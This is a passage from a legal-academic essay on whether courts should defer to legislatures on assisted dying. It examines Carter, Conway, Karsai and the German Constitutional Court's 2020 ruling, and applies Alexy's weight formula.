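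Parliament needed more time, and in January 2016 the Court gave it four more months. A majority let patients ask a judge for permission in the meantime, much as Lady Hale had proposed in *Nicklinson*. According to ACLRC (2016), a civil liberties research centre in Alberta, the dissenting judges thought the case unsuitable for creating such a procedure and repeated that complex schemes were Parliament's responsibility.

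The Act that Parliament passed in June 2016 was narrower than the Court's ruling, because it allowed assisted dying only if the patient's natural death was reasonably foreseeable. A Quebec judge struck down that condition in *Truchon* (2019), and the federal government did not appeal. *Truchon* is a hard case for the reasoning in *Carter*, because the 2016 Act was a detailed regulatory scheme that elected members had recently debated, and so had a better claim to deference than the old ban.

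Parliament removed the condition in 2021. Canadian law now has two tracks, one for patients whose deaths are reasonably foreseeable and one, with extra safeguards, for those whose deaths are not. On either track, patients must be suffering intolerably and able to make decisions about their health, and two independent assessors must confirm that they qualify.

The 2021 Act excluded people whose only condition is a mental illness, at first for two years. MAiD in Canada, Magennis and Carlson, who oppose the exclusion, describe in *Federal Government to Indefinitely Extend Mental Illness Exclusion* (2026) how Parliament extended it in 2023 and again in 2024, until 17 March 2027. Aiello reports in *Liberals table bill restricting access to MAID for mental illness* (2026) that the justice minister, Sean Fraser, introduced Bill C-41 on 27 October 2026 to make the exclusion indefinite, as a special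 parliamentary committee had recommended. The bill would also let people with illnesses such as Alzheimer's request an assisted death in advance, in provinces that choose to allow it and pass their own safeguards.

The case for the exclusion is largely epistemic. The committee heard from dozens of experts, most of whom opposed the expansion, and Aiello notes how hard it can be to determine that a mental illness is irremediable. *Carter* does not settle whether that difficulty justifies the exclusion. The Court limited its declaration to the facts before it and had described psychiatric cases in Belgium as outside those limits. But if someone challenges the exclusion, the government will probably have to prove that doctors cannot identify the patients who will not recover. The experts' testimony could help if it stands up to cross-examination, but the committee's recommendation alone would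 not be enough.

### The trial judge's predictions

Smith predicted that Canadian doctors would follow the rules, that they could usually detect pressure on patients, and that assisted dying would not fall disproportionately on vulnerable groups. *Truchon* was the most direct court test of these predictions. The judge heard evidence about the first years of the Canadian system and found no sign of abuse or of a heightened risk to vulnerable people. This supports Smith's predictions, but the system then covered only patients whose deaths were reasonably foreseeable.

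Smith's evidence was weaker for the people Parliament made eligible in 2021. She thought Oregon was the best guide to Canada, but Oregon's law applied only to patients expected to die within six months. A disabled person with decades to live may ask to die partly because she cannot get decent housing or care, and a doctor deciding how to respond to her would learn little from the Oregon studies. The Dutch and Belgian systems included people who were not dying, but Smith had warned against drawing conclusions from those countries.

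The number of assisted deaths cannot settle the matter either. Assisted deaths now make up about one in twenty deaths in Canada, more than many people expected in 2012. A high number could mean that many patients freely chose this, or that the safeguards are letting too many people through. To tell which, researchers would need to know why individual patients asked to die, and Smith had already pointed out that statistics cannot reveal hidden pressure.

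Montero's prediction that the conditions would loosen has partly come true. Within five years of adopting the requirement that death be reasonably foreseeable, Canada dropped it. It then planned to admit people whose only condition is a mental illness, a group outside the limits the Supreme Court set in 2015. But in the Belgian cases Montero described, an oversight body loosened the conditions through its reading of the existing rules, whereas in Canada a court ruling and a new Act widened them openly. Parliament has so far also postponed the expansion to mental illness each time it was due.

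## Conway and Karsai: courts that heard the evidence and still deferred

Noel Conway was diagnosed with motor neurone disease in 2014, and by 2018, when he was 68, he needed a machine to help him breathe for about 23 hours a day. He wanted a doctor to prescribe a drug that he could take himself once he had six months or less to live. He filed expert evidence with the British courts and proposed specific rules for allowing this, which supplied much of what the claimants in *Nicklinson* had left out.

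Conway's scheme, as the Court of Appeal explained in *R (Conway) -v- SSJ* (2018), covered only adults whom doctors expected to die within six months. Patients would need the mental capacity to decide, a voluntary, clear, settled and informed wish to die, and the ability to perform the final act themselves. They would make a written request in front of a witness. The treating doctor would consult an independent doctor, who would examine the patient and confirm that she met the conditions. A High Court judge would then review the evidence and decide whether to give permission, much as Lady Hale had suggested in *Nicklinson*.

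Three High Court judges dismissed the claim in October 2017, and the Court of Appeal upheld their decision in June 2018. Neither court thought the claim premature. In *Conway, R (On the Application Of) v The Secretary of State for Justice*, the High Court judges said that waiting had made sense in 2014 only because Parliament was about to debate Lord Falconer's bill, and that they now had a duty to decide. Since timing cannot explain the result, *Conway* is a better test than *Nicklinson* of whether courts still defer once they have evidence.

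### What the experts disagreed about

Conway filed reports from seven experts, including Linda Ganzini, the Oregon researcher who had impressed the trial judge in *Carter*. The government filed three, including one from Ilora Finlay, who had also testified in *Carter*.

The witnesses disagreed about whether doctors can tell that a patient has less than six months to live. Finlay thought nobody could predict this with reasonable accuracy for motor neurone disease. Conway's own expert, Michael Barnes, thought a doctor could sometimes say that death within six months was more likely than not, but only for certain forms of the disease. Conway himself had lived longer than his doctors first expected.

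Finlay also cited a survey of 1,000 family doctors, of whom only 14 per cent would agree to assess a patient who wanted help to die. Many patients would therefore have to find a doctor who barely knew them and might miss signs of pressure. She accepted that a family court which questioned doctors, social workers and relatives would ease this worry. Conway's barrister, Nathalie Lieven, complained that the High Court had ignored this concession. The Court of Appeal replied that it was unclear how the judge in Conway's scheme would test the evidence, or who would pay for the investigation.

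The evidence hardest for Conway to answer concerned patients who feel they are a burden. In surveys of people seeking assisted suicide in Oregon, 48.9 per cent gave the burden on their family, friends or caregivers as one reason. This does not show that it was the decisive reason or that anyone had pressed them. But the High Court thought a judge would often be unable to tell, and Lieven accepted that a court might well fail to detect indirect social pressure.

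Her best evidence for the safeguard came from Canada, where judges decided 17 requests in 2016 while Parliament was preparing its new law. One judge thought the criteria provided "an effective safeguard against potential risks to vulnerable people". The High Court did not discuss these cases. The cases show that judges can run such a procedure, but a few months of decisions could not show how often judges missed hidden pressure.

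No lawyer cross-examined the experts in *Conway*, and neither side had asked to. The Court of Appeal approved of this because it doubted that cross-examination would settle the experts' disagreements. Its view is hard to reconcile with *Carter*, where the trial judge used cross-examination to decide which experts to trust, or with Lord Mance's refusal in *Nicklinson* to assess the risks without it. *Conway* therefore shows that a court can still defer after considering a large body of written evidence, but not that it would do so after a full trial.

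The High Court also said the issue was whether Parliament had "a proper basis" for keeping the ban, which made a full trial seem unnecessary. A government can usually show this by citing respectable experts who support its position, even if a judge who weighed all the evidence would side with the opposing experts.

The High Court judges did not defer on every question, however. They concluded for themselves that approval by a judge would not solve the main problem, which they, like Lord Sumption, took to be the competent patient who feels that she is a burden. They distinguished *Carter* partly because they had made their own findings on different evidence. They relied on Parliament's judgment mainly on questions the evidence could not settle, such as how people would behave if the law changed.

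### The reasons for leaving the ban to Parliament

| Reason | Court | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament represents the community on questions of morals and social policy | Both | Democratic |
| Parliament had declined to adopt much the same scheme | Both | Democratic |
| Someone must decide how much remaining risk is acceptable | Both | Democratic |
| Parliament had investigated the subject more thoroughly than a court could | Both | Epistemic |
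| Parliament can consult the public and engage its own experts | Court of Appeal | Epistemic |
| The experts disagreed, and a court could not reliably resolve their disagreement | Court of Appeal | Epistemic |
| A court can consider only the scheme that the claimant proposes | Court of Appeal | Epistemic |

The claim that Parliament had investigated more thoroughly depended heavily on a House of Lords committee that studied Lord Joffe's bill. The committee took evidence from many organisations and visited Oregon, the Netherlands and Switzerland. But it reported in 2005, twelve years before the High Court's ruling, and Lord Joffe's bill had neither a six-month limit nor a requirement that a judge approve each death. Parliament could therefore learn little from the committee's work about the safeguard at the centre of Conway's case. The committee also recorded its witnesses' disagreements and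 asked Parliament to debate them, but did not conclude that only a total ban would protect people.

The argument about consultation has a different weakness, because it would support deferring to a report by the Law Commission, an unelected body that advises on law reform, as readily as to a vote in Parliament. The Court of Appeal said that "Parliament, or indeed the Law Commission" could consult the public, while a court could not.

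The democratic reasons for deference were much stronger than in *Nicklinson*. In June 2015 the Labour MP Rob Marris introduced a bill with nearly the same conditions as Conway's scheme, including approval by a High Court judge. On 11 September 2015 the House of Commons debated it for more than four hours and rejected it by 330 votes to 118. The judges in *Conway* could therefore cite a clear decision by elected members on nearly the same proposal, which Lord Sumption could not do in *Nicklinson*.

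The Court of Appeal came close to separating the two grounds when it discussed the risk to vulnerable people. It said that conflicting evidence limited a court's ability to measure the risk, and that how much weight to give the risk was a policy decision for Parliament. Better evidence could allow a court to measure the risk, but deciding its weight would still be for Parliament.

The High Court also accepted broader aims for the ban than the Canadian judges had in *Carter*. Lieven wanted the courts to consider only the protection of vulnerable people, but the High Court thought the ban also upheld the sanctity of life and patients' trust in their doctors. Evidence about safeguards has little bearing on the sanctity of life, but researchers can study trust. The judges relied on research by the British Medical Association in which most doctors expected a change in the law to harm their relationships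 with patients. Lieven pointed out that members of the public in the same research were more evenly divided, and their views seem at least as relevant to whether patients would trust their doctors.

In November 2018 the Supreme Court refused permission to appeal in *R (on the application of Conway) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2018), which ended the case. The panel accepted that judges could reasonably disagree about whether the ban was justified and whether to make a declaration, and said that its own members did. But it thought Conway's chances of winning were too low to justify a hearing.

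### Dániel Karsai's case in Strasbourg

Dániel Karsai was a prominent human rights lawyer in Budapest. Doctors diagnosed him with ALS, a form of motor neurone disease, in August 2022, when he was in his mid-forties. He expected to end up "imprisoned in his own body" and wanted a doctor's help to shorten that stage of the disease. In Hungary, anyone who helps someone commit suicide faces one to five years in prison, and the offence also covers help given to a Hungarian abroad. Hungarian law let terminally ill patients refuse life-sustaining treatment, but Karsai was unlikely to need any until the very end.

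In *Dániel Karsai v. Hungary* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights called experts on its own initiative, which the Court of Appeal had said an English court could not do. The judges and the lawyers for both sides questioned two of the experts in private in November 2023.

Régis Aubry, a French palliative care doctor, said that good care, with deep sedation at the end, allowed most patients with ALS to die peacefully. But a few no longer saw any meaning in their lives, and no medicine could treat this "existential suffering". He also warned that a patient's wish to die often changes as the disease progresses. In Oregon, many patients who qualified for lethal drugs never collected or took them, which he thought showed hesitation.

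Another possible explanation for the Oregon figures is that some patients want the drugs mainly for reassurance. Nugent (2026), in *UK End of Life Bill*, writes that his wife's quality of life "soared" once she had made plans to end her life, and that she later died of cancer without carrying them out. The figures alone cannot show which explanation is right for most patients.

The other expert, Judit Sándor, a professor at the Central European University, said Hungary did not seem to have enough hospice care. She did not want assisted dying to become a way out for people in poverty. She also thought attitudes to death differed between western and eastern Europe, and that some societies still avoided discussing it.

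Karsai argued that the government had little evidence for its fears about pressure on vulnerable people and loss of trust in doctors. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that data were scarce, but did not think this made the fears unfounded. It added that statistics alone could not settle all of them, because some depended on a society's moral values. The Canadian judges in *Carter* had refused to accept a speculative fear as a justification, but the European judges were more willing to let Hungary act on one, partly because they did not think it was their job to decide how much risk was acceptable.

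On 13 June 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled by six votes to one that Hungary had not violated Karsai's right to private life. By the same majority, it rejected his complaint that the law discriminated against patients who had no life-sustaining treatment to refuse. The court accepted that the case concerned a core part of his private life, which would normally narrow the state's margin of appreciation. It still allowed Hungary a "considerable" margin because European countries disagreed about assisted dying, the moral questions were sensitive, and allowing it would require decisions about health care and resources.

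Judge Gilberto Felici, dissenting, argued that a risk of abuse is not a legal argument against recognising a right, because a state has a duty to prevent abuse and the tools to do it. This argument is incomplete, since some abuse may be impossible to detect, but it puts the burden on the government to explain why its safeguards would fail. His stronger point was that the majority relied on palliative care as an alternative to assisted dying, although Aubry had said that no medicine relieved the kind of suffering Karsai described.

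Judge Krzysztof Wojtyczek agreed that Karsai should lose, but thought the court should not have admitted the case. In his view, the Convention's protection of life rules out assisted dying everywhere, so neither Hungary nor any other country has a choice for the court to defer to.

### Subsidiarity and European consensus

The Strasbourg court had a reason to defer that no national court has, which is the principle of subsidiarity. Under this principle, national authorities have the main responsibility for protecting Convention rights, and the international court supervises them. The Convention's preamble has stated the principle expressly since 2021. Subsidiarity reflects an agreement among sovereign countries to meet a common minimum standard while keeping the right to differ above it.

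Subsidiarity is separate from the epistemic and democratic grounds because it does not depend on which national body decides or how well informed that body is. The Strasbourg judges noted that Karsai's complaint could still reach Hungary's Constitutional Court, whose judges are not elected by popular vote. They also treated court rulings that had opened the way to assisted dying in Germany and Italy as part of a legitimate European development. A British judge cannot rely on subsidiarity to defer to Parliament, because British courts are among the national authorities with the main responsibility for protecting Convention rights.

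The Strasbourg court surveyed 42 European states to see how far they agreed on assisted dying. Five had legalised both euthanasia and assisted suicide, though Portugal's law was not yet in force, and seven more allowed some form of assisted suicide. The judges saw a trend towards legalisation but no consensus, since most countries still punished assisted dying. In an earlier case about Belgium, the court had held that allowing assisted dying does not in itself violate the right to life, and in *Karsai* it rejected the claim that Hungary had to allow it (Martin, 2024).

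A European consensus can be useful evidence, because a government's prediction of harm becomes less believable if many countries have tried the practice without that harm. Agreement among countries also makes it easier for an international court to say that it is applying a shared standard, not imposing its own. But counting countries is an odd way to decide whether one patient's rights have been violated. Felici thought the majority had given too little weight to the worldwide trend towards legalisation. Wojtyczek made the opposite objection, that a human rights treaty should protect people against trends, as its drafters intended after the 1930s and 1940s.

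The method is also partly circular. Some of the countries in the trend changed their laws because their own judges refused to defer. If every national court had waited for a consensus, Strasbourg would have had less of a trend to notice. *Right to Self-determined Death, European Court, and European Convention on Human Rights* (2024) makes the related criticism that the court, by relying on the margin, may be abdicating its responsibility to protect rights uniformly across Europe. That criticism is fair if the Convention contains a right to assisted dying, but that was the question the judges had to decide.

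The British courts in *Conway* relied on this reasoning more than they should have. The government argued that because Strasbourg had left the matter within Britain's margin of appreciation, a British court should go no further. The Court of Appeal rejected this as circular, because the margin itself left British judges free to decide. Yet both British courts counted the law in other European countries in Parliament's favour. The laws of France or Poland may be weak evidence that a ban is reasonable, but they have no bearing on whether Parliament or the courts should decide in Britain.

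### What "better placed" means

Judges in both cases said that another body was "better placed" or "best placed" to decide, but they did not always mean the same thing by it.

The High Court was referring to Parliament's knowledge when it said that Parliament was better placed to assess the likely impact of a change in the law, and it cited committee investigations in support. The Court of Appeal said that Parliament was better placed to decide how much weight to give a risk. It was describing a policy decision, so it mainly meant that Parliament had the authority to make it.

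In *Karsai*, the Strasbourg judges said that national authorities were best placed to assess priorities, the use of resources and social needs. By this they mostly meant that national authorities had local knowledge. They thought the effects of assisted dying on Hungarian society "can only be properly appraised by the national authorities". A court in Strasbourg knows less than Hungarians do about Hungarian hospitals and families. The argument also extends to values, since the government claimed to know better what Hungarians believe about life and death, although a Hungarian judge could make much the same claim.

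Local knowledge is also worth little unless national authorities use it. The Hungarian ban dates from 1878, and the government did not dispute that no national authority had substantially reviewed it, apart from the Constitutional Court in a 2003 ruling. The European Court of Human Rights found Karsai's complaint about this understandable but declined to give it decisive weight, partly because most European countries still had similar bans. The court had been stricter in *Hirst*, where the lack of a substantive debate on prisoners' right to vote counted against the United Kingdom. Subsidiarity can explain why an international court leaves discretion to a country that has not recently reconsidered its law, but the result is harder to describe as respect for Hungary's superior knowledge or for a choice made by its present parliament.

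### What Parliament did with the question

The Commons kept to its 2015 position for almost ten years. In 2024 a Labour member, Kim Leadbeater, introduced the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill for England and Wales. The Commons passed it in June 2025 by 314 votes to 291. It was a private member's bill, meaning one introduced without the government's sponsorship, and such bills get little parliamentary time.

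The bill then went to the House of Lords. *Why assisted dying bill is returning to Parliament* (Macdonald, 2026) reports that it ran out of time there after a group of peers tabled hundreds of amendments, and that critics accused them of deliberately prolonging debate to stop it passing. Another Labour member, Lauren Edwards, reintroduced the bill in June 2026. According to the Morning Star's *Labour MP launches new bid to legalise assisted dying*, she urged peers "not to block" it this time.

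The new bill again covered adults whom doctors expected to die within six months. As Nugent describes it, two doctors would assess each patient at least seven days apart, and then a panel would review the case, whereas Conway had wanted a judge to do so. LifeNews' *British Parliament Defeats Bill to Legalize Assisted Suicide* (2026), an article by opponents of the bill, reports that the Commons defeated it by 286 votes to 270 on 11 September 2026, exactly eleven years after rejecting Marris's bill. The bill therefore never reached the Lords, and the ban in the Suicide Act remains for now. The article predicts that the vote has settled the matter for a generation, but the health law professor Mullock (2026), in *Comment*, thinks the debate is far from over.

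This record supports the democratic ground better than anything Lord Sumption could cite in 2014. Elected members voted on specific proposals in 2015, 2025 and 2026, and each time they could have decided either way. The margin in 2026 was 16 votes, but a narrow majority has the same democratic authority as a large one. PoliticsHome's opinion article *The fresh vote on assisted dying* (2026) treated the vote as a test of democracy as well as a matter of life and death. But even if most voters wanted the bill to pass, and so had a complaint against their representatives, judges would still have no mandate.

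The record supports deference to Parliament's superior knowledge much less than deference to its democratic authority. The Commons approved the proposal and then rejected it fifteen months later, with no general election in between. Some members may have learned about real problems from the scrutiny in the Lords. Others may have weighed the same considerations differently, or stayed away. A court would need to find out which of these explains the change before deferring to Parliament's knowledge, but it can rely on the latest vote if it is deferring to Parliament's authority.

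Deference is most awkward in the period between those two votes. The elected house had voted to change the law, and the ban remained because the unelected house had not finished considering the bill. Lord Bingham had warned against campaigners achieving in court what they could not achieve in Parliament, but here they had persuaded the elected house. A judge who refused a declaration then out of respect for democracy would have had to explain why the old law still represented the democratic choice. She could have said that the House of Lords is part of the constitution and that a bill is not law until it completes the legislative process. That is a reason to leave the ban in force, which a declaration would have done anyway, but a much weaker reason to presume that the ban is justified.

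Under the Parliament Acts, the Commons can usually pass a bill without the Lords' consent if it approves the same bill in two successive sessions. It declined to do so when it defeated the bill in September 2026, which made it reasonable again to treat the ban as the choice of elected members. The process behind that choice is still open to criticism. The Institute for Government's *The public must be properly engaged before assisted dying legislation returns* argues that such legislation deserves more than the private members' bill system can offer. If members rejected the bill because they had too little time to repair it, their vote is weaker evidence of what they think of assisted dying itself.

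A legislature's long inaction weakens the democratic ground for deference more than the defeat of a bill does, because it leaves a court with no recent choice to respect. The Court of Appeal recognised this when it compared *Conway* with a challenge to Northern Ireland's abortion laws. Most of the Supreme Court judges in that challenge thought the laws breached the right to private life in some circumstances, although they had no jurisdiction to make a declaration. The Court of Appeal said one difference was that nobody could be sure the Northern Ireland Assembly would ever address the question, whereas Parliament had debated assisted dying repeatedly.

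For people in Paul Lamb's position, Parliament's record still looks more like inaction. Conway's scheme and all the bills since 2014 applied only to patients with six months or less to live, so none would have helped someone facing decades of paralysis. A member who opposes assisted dying even for the terminally ill would presumably oppose it for Lamb too. But the 270 members who supported the 2026 bill may disagree about him, and the vote did not cover cases like his.

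## The German ruling of 2020: deference on risk, none on morals

Before 2015, German law punished neither suicide nor helping someone else to commit it, and several associations offered help as a service. On 6 November 2015 a cross-party majority in the Bundestag, the elected chamber of the German parliament, voted to make such services a crime. Under section 217 of the Criminal Code, anyone who provided or arranged an opportunity for suicide as a "professionalised service" faced up to three years in prison. A person could commit the offence without seeking a profit, and by helping only one person if they intended to help others later. A doctor willing to assist more than one patient therefore risked prosecution. Relatives and close friends were exempt unless they acted professionally themselves.

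The Bundestag chose among four bills after intense debate. One of the bills it rejected would have expressly allowed doctors to help patients end their lives if their illness was irreversible and probably terminal. The German legislature had therefore made the kind of deliberate choice that was missing in *Nicklinson*.

Seriously ill people who wanted an association's help to end their lives challenged section 217 before the Federal Constitutional Court, as did associations, doctors and lawyers who advised on assisted suicide. Two of the complainants died before the ruling. The court declared the section void in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 26 February 2020*. According to Göken and Zwießler's *Assisted Suicide in Germany*, this was the first time it had struck down a criminal prohibition in the Code.

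The Court derived a right to a self-determined death from Articles 1(1) and 2(1) of the Basic Law, the German constitution, which protect human dignity and the free development of one's personality. In the Court's view, a person who freely decides to die is acting on her own idea of what makes life worth living, and the state may not judge her reasons. The right therefore does not depend on illness. It would cover someone like Paul Lamb, whom the British bills left out, and a person in good health. It includes the freedom to accept help from someone who offers it, but it obliges nobody to help.

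### A prediction that only had to be tenable

The Bundestag had feared that an association whose business was assisted suicide might not check whether a client had really made up her mind. It had also feared that assisted suicide might come to seem so normal that old and ill people would feel others expected it of them.

The judges heard experts and the parties over two days in April 2019. The evidence for the first fear was fairly good. Associations had assisted the suicides of people with physical or mental illnesses without looking at their medical records or making sure that a specialist had examined and advised them. The experts said that 80 to 90 per cent of people who survive an unpremeditated suicide attempt later consider it a mistake. They also said that depression, which even doctors often miss, limits the capacity to consent in 20 to 25 per cent of people who kill themselves.

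The second fear had much less evidence behind it. Assisted deaths had increased in Switzerland, the Netherlands and Belgium, but the Court acknowledged that this might only mean that more people accepted the practice. No research had proved that old people were under pressure, and the experts could offer only signs of it. Dutch care homes openly offered assisted dying, and some elderly people near the border had moved to German homes as a result. Oregon's health system did not cover certain treatments for terminal illness but reimbursed the cost of assisted suicide. In its press release, *Criminalisation of assisted suicide services unconstitutional* (2020), the Court also mentioned studies in which people often gave not wanting to burden others as a motive.

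The Court can check a legislature's predictions only for evident errors, ask whether they are tenable, or, most strictly, review their substance in full. When a law seriously interferes with an important right, doubts about the facts should normally not count against the right's holder. Under that rule, the fear of social pressure might have counted for very little. But the judges relaxed the rule because section 217 also served life and autonomy, which the state has a constitutional duty to protect, and because there were no reliable findings on the long-term effects of legal assisted-suicide services. It was enough that the Bundestag had the available information right and had drawn a tenable conclusion from it.

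German lawyers call this leeway the legislature's prerogative to assess facts. The Court's reason for it is closer to authority than to knowledge, although the leeway looks like the epistemic ground for deference. When the Court discussed using criminal law against dangers of this kind, it reasoned that a legislature that had to wait for proof could not act against serious dangers that science cannot yet measure. This concerns who is responsible for acting when nobody knows the answer. The Court never suggested that members of the Bundestag understood old people's fears better than the experts at the hearing did.

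### No criminal law for a moral consensus

The judges deferred to the Bundestag on risk but not on morals. They held that a criminal statute may not directly aim to preserve a consensus on moral values. The Bundestag could not justify a ban on assisted suicide on the grounds that most Germans disapproved of it, or that a ban would keep it taboo or merely keep the number of cases low. Lord Sumption would have left both the risk and the moral choice to Parliament.

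The Court cited a dissent for this principle. In 2008 it had upheld the criminal ban on incest between siblings. The majority relied on reasons such as protecting families and preventing genetic harm, but also referred to a general conviction in society that incest deserves punishment. Justice Winfried Hassemer dissented, arguing that criminal law should not protect moral ideas as such. In 2020 the Court adopted his view without explaining where the earlier majority had gone wrong.

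The principle did not decide the case, because the Bundestag had not defended section 217 as protecting morals. It had said that the ban protected people's free choice and, through it, their lives, and the Court accepted both aims as legitimate. The Court even accepted the aim of preventing assisted suicide from becoming normal, on the theory that normality creates pressure. This weakens the principle considerably, because a member of the Bundestag who simply thinks suicide is wrong can support the same ban by predicting pressure. The prediction only has to be tenable, and judges can seldom tell whether she believes it.

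The Court also took a side on the moral question. It called the free human personality the highest value of the constitution, and held that the legislature was not free to decide whether suicide and help with it should go unpunished. Someone who believes that people have no right to end their own lives will find this as partisan as a ban. The Basic Law puts dignity first and binds the Bundestag to it, which the Court could cite in its defence, but Article 1 does not mention suicide, and the judges had to reject a serious argument that a person who kills herself destroys the basis of her own dignity. On Waldron's view of disagreement about rights, the elected members had at least as good a claim to interpret dignity as the eight judges who overruled them.

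### Why the ban failed

In *Carter* the ban failed at the necessity stage, and the Canadian judges never reached the final stage, which weighs the right against the danger. The German judges doubted that the ban was necessary but left the question open, because there was too little evidence on how well milder measures would work. They decided the case at the final stage, where the value judgment is explicit.

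Section 217 still allowed a doctor to assist in an isolated case, and the Bundestag had relied on this when it defended the ban as moderate. The Court found that the option was mostly theoretical, because few doctors were willing and most of the regional medical chambers prohibited assistance in their professional codes. A patient's chances of getting help therefore depended on where she lived. The Court also held that palliative care was no substitute for someone who had freely decided against it, and that the state could not send people abroad to use a right that its own constitution guaranteed. One complainant told the judges that an association's promise of help, made before the ban, had allowed him to accept his illness and not end his life straight away.

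The Bundestag's belief that other help was available was also a factual assumption, but the Court did not defer to it because the judges could check it by reading the professional codes. The Court deferred only on factual questions that nobody could settle yet, such as how attitudes to old age in Germany would develop over the coming decades.

The Court concluded that the ban treated every decision to die as unfree, and that even protecting other people could not justify leaving an individual with no real option of assisted suicide. It struck down the offence immediately, whereas the Canadian court had delayed its ruling for a year to give Parliament time to respond. The Bundestag may still require counselling and waiting periods, license associations, prohibit especially dangerous forms of help, and punish those who break the rules. But it may not reserve assisted suicide for people with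 an incurable or terminal illness, because that would mean judging their motives. Limiting it to people expected to die within six months, as the recent British bills do, would therefore be unconstitutional in Germany.

### Alexy's weight formula

A court can thus accept a legislature's prediction of a grave danger and still strike down the law. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy helps to explain how with an account of balancing that he set out in the postscript to *A Theory of Constitutional Rights* (2002) and refined in later articles. The account separates how bad a danger is from how strong the evidence for it is.

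Alexy's first law of balancing is that the more a measure harms one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing one. His second law is that the more serious an interference with a constitutional right is, the more certain the premises behind it must be. If courts always demanded certainty, a parliament could do very little, since predictions about society are rarely certain. Alexy therefore allows the legislature "epistemic discretion", permission to act on uncertain premises within limits that tighten as the interference becomes more serious. He illustrates it with a 1994 decision in which the Federal Constitutional Court let the criminal ban on cannabis stand, although the evidence did not settle whether punishment or legalisation would better reduce the harm.

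Alexy's term "epistemic discretion" is slightly misleading, because a parliament can have this discretion without knowing any more than the court. He calls it epistemic because the uncertainty is about knowledge, but he justifies it by the democratic principle that an elected legislature has the authority to take important decisions.

His weight formula puts these ideas together. Let principle 1 be the right, and principle 2 the interest that the law protects. Then:

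W = (I1 × G1 × R1) / (I2 × G2 × R2)

| Term | Meaning | Alexy's scale |
|---|---|---|
| I, intensity of interference | I1: how badly the law harms the right. I2: how badly the other interest would suffer without the law | Light 1, moderate 2, serious 4 |
| G, abstract weight | How important the principle is in general, apart from this case | Low 1, medium 2, high 4 |
| R, reliability of premises | How well the evidence supports the claims about harm on that side | Certain 1, plausible 1/2, not evidently false 1/4 |

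The right prevails if W is greater than 1, and the law prevails if it is less than 1. If W is exactly 1, Alexy leaves the choice to the legislature. The values double at each step because he thinks a right gains force at an increasing rate as the interference with it deepens. The three values of R roughly match the Court's three levels of review.

R is not the probability of harm in a particular case. If researchers had firmly established that one patient in a thousand gives in to pressure, R2 would be 1, and I2 would have to reflect the rarity of the harm.

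The Court's 2020 findings fit the formula, although the Court did not use it. The Court called the interference with the right particularly serious, so I1 is 4. The effect was certain, because associations had stopped their work when section 217 came into force, so R1 is 1. Pressure on old people to die would also be a grave harm, so I2 is 4. But the prediction of such pressure was only tenable, so R2 is 1/2. The Court described the interests on the two sides as equal in standing, so the abstract weights cancel. That gives W = (4 × 1) / (4 × 1/2) = 4/2 = 2, and the right prevails.

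### What each ground for deference does to the numbers

Suppose a judge would call the danger plausible on the evidence she has heard, but the legislature has studied it for years and considers it certain. If she defers on the epistemic ground, she trusts the legislature's assessment and raises R2 from 1/2 to 1, which lowers W to 1. The two sides then have equal weight, and the law stands.

A judge who defers on the democratic ground has no reason to change these values: she still thinks that the danger is only plausible and that W is 2. But she thinks judges should not overrule elected legislators on a close moral question, so she intervenes only if W is greater than, say, 2 rather than 1. The law stands again, though she believes it strikes the wrong balance. Alexy's formula has no separate term for this higher threshold, but raising the threshold is a natural way to express her deference.

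| What the judge does | R2 | W | She intervenes if W is above | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not defer | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | Law falls |
| Trusts the legislature's knowledge | 1 | 1 | 1 | Law stands |
| Respects the legislature's authority | 1/2 | 2 | 2 | Law stands |

Now suppose a trial shows that the prediction of social pressure has almost no support, so that R2 drops to 1/4 and W rises to 4. The judge in the second row no longer has any reason to trust the legislature's figure. The judge in the third row keeps her threshold of 2, but W now exceeds it, so she strikes the law down. Better evidence can therefore show that a law is too unbalanced to be upheld on the democratic ground.

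The table also shows that a judge whose real reason is that the choice belongs to parliament should not justify her ruling by treating a weak prediction as a strong one. That would present a claim about authority as a finding of fact, which later courts might rely on.

The German judges accepted the prediction as tenable, which gave it more weight than an unproven fear would normally receive against so important a right. In the formula, this modestly increases R2, for example from 1/4 to 1/2, which lowers W from 4 to 2. The judges did not raise the threshold above 1, despite the Bundestag's long debate and clear vote. Because W was still above the threshold, they could defer on the prediction and still strike down the ban.

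In a 2014 article on formal principles, Alexy divided R into two factors, one for empirical premises and one for normative ones. A legislature can then claim to be more reliable about values as well as facts. Chan discusses this claim to moral insight, which is still an epistemic claim. A judge who accepted it would adjust R, and would need some reason to think that members of parliament judge moral questions better than she does.

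### Are the numbers invented?

Many critics object that no instrument measures how seriously a law interferes with a right, so a judge who enters a 4 into a balancing formula has already made the moral judgment that the formula appears to calculate. Jürgen Habermas complained that courts have no rational standards for balancing and so weigh interests arbitrarily or out of habit. The legal theorist Stavros Tsakyrakis argued in 2009 that the language of balancing gives moral choices a false air of objectivity.

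Alexy agrees that the numbers do not come from measurement. He uses them to stand for judgments such as "this interference is serious", each of which a court has to defend with reasons. He compares the formula with the rules of logic, which show what premises a conclusion needs but do not guarantee that those premises are true. He thinks people can often judge seriousness sensibly. A duty to print health warnings on cigarette packets interferes only lightly with tobacco companies' freedom to do business, a complete ban on their products would interfere seriously, and few people would say the opposite. He keeps the scale coarse because nobody could justify finer distinctions.

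This is a good answer to Habermas, who doubted that anyone could give reasons for the inputs. It answers the complaint about false precision only in some cases. In the German example, the two sides are equal in everything except reliability, so any value of R2 below 1, not just 1/2, makes W greater than 1. But if the interference is moderate and certain, while the danger is serious and only plausible, then W = (2 × 1) / (4 × 1/2) = 1, a stalemate. If "plausible" were worth 0.6 instead of 0.5, W would be about 0.83 and the law would win, while at 0.4, W would be 1.25 and the right would win. Nobody can say which figure is correct, so in such a case the arithmetic adds nothing to the judge's sense of the balance.

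The critics could also point to the 2020 judgment itself. If new research proved the danger of social pressure, R2 would become 1. W would then be 1, and the Bundestag could keep its ban. Yet the Court wrote that people must always have a realistic way to carry out a free decision to die, which suggests that it would have struck down the ban anyway. The formula can match that result if the right has a greater abstract weight than the interest in protecting life and free choice. With G1 at 4 and G2 at 2, W goes back up to 2. But the Court had described the competing interests as equal in standing, so a judge who chose those figures might only be choosing them to get the answer she wanted.

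Alexy could reasonably say that the formula helps here too. It shows that anyone who would strike down the ban even if the danger were proved has to explain why autonomy counts for more than life, or why the right has a core that no danger can outweigh. Either explanation would be a moral claim that no expert at the hearing could have supplied.

### The Bundestag since 2020

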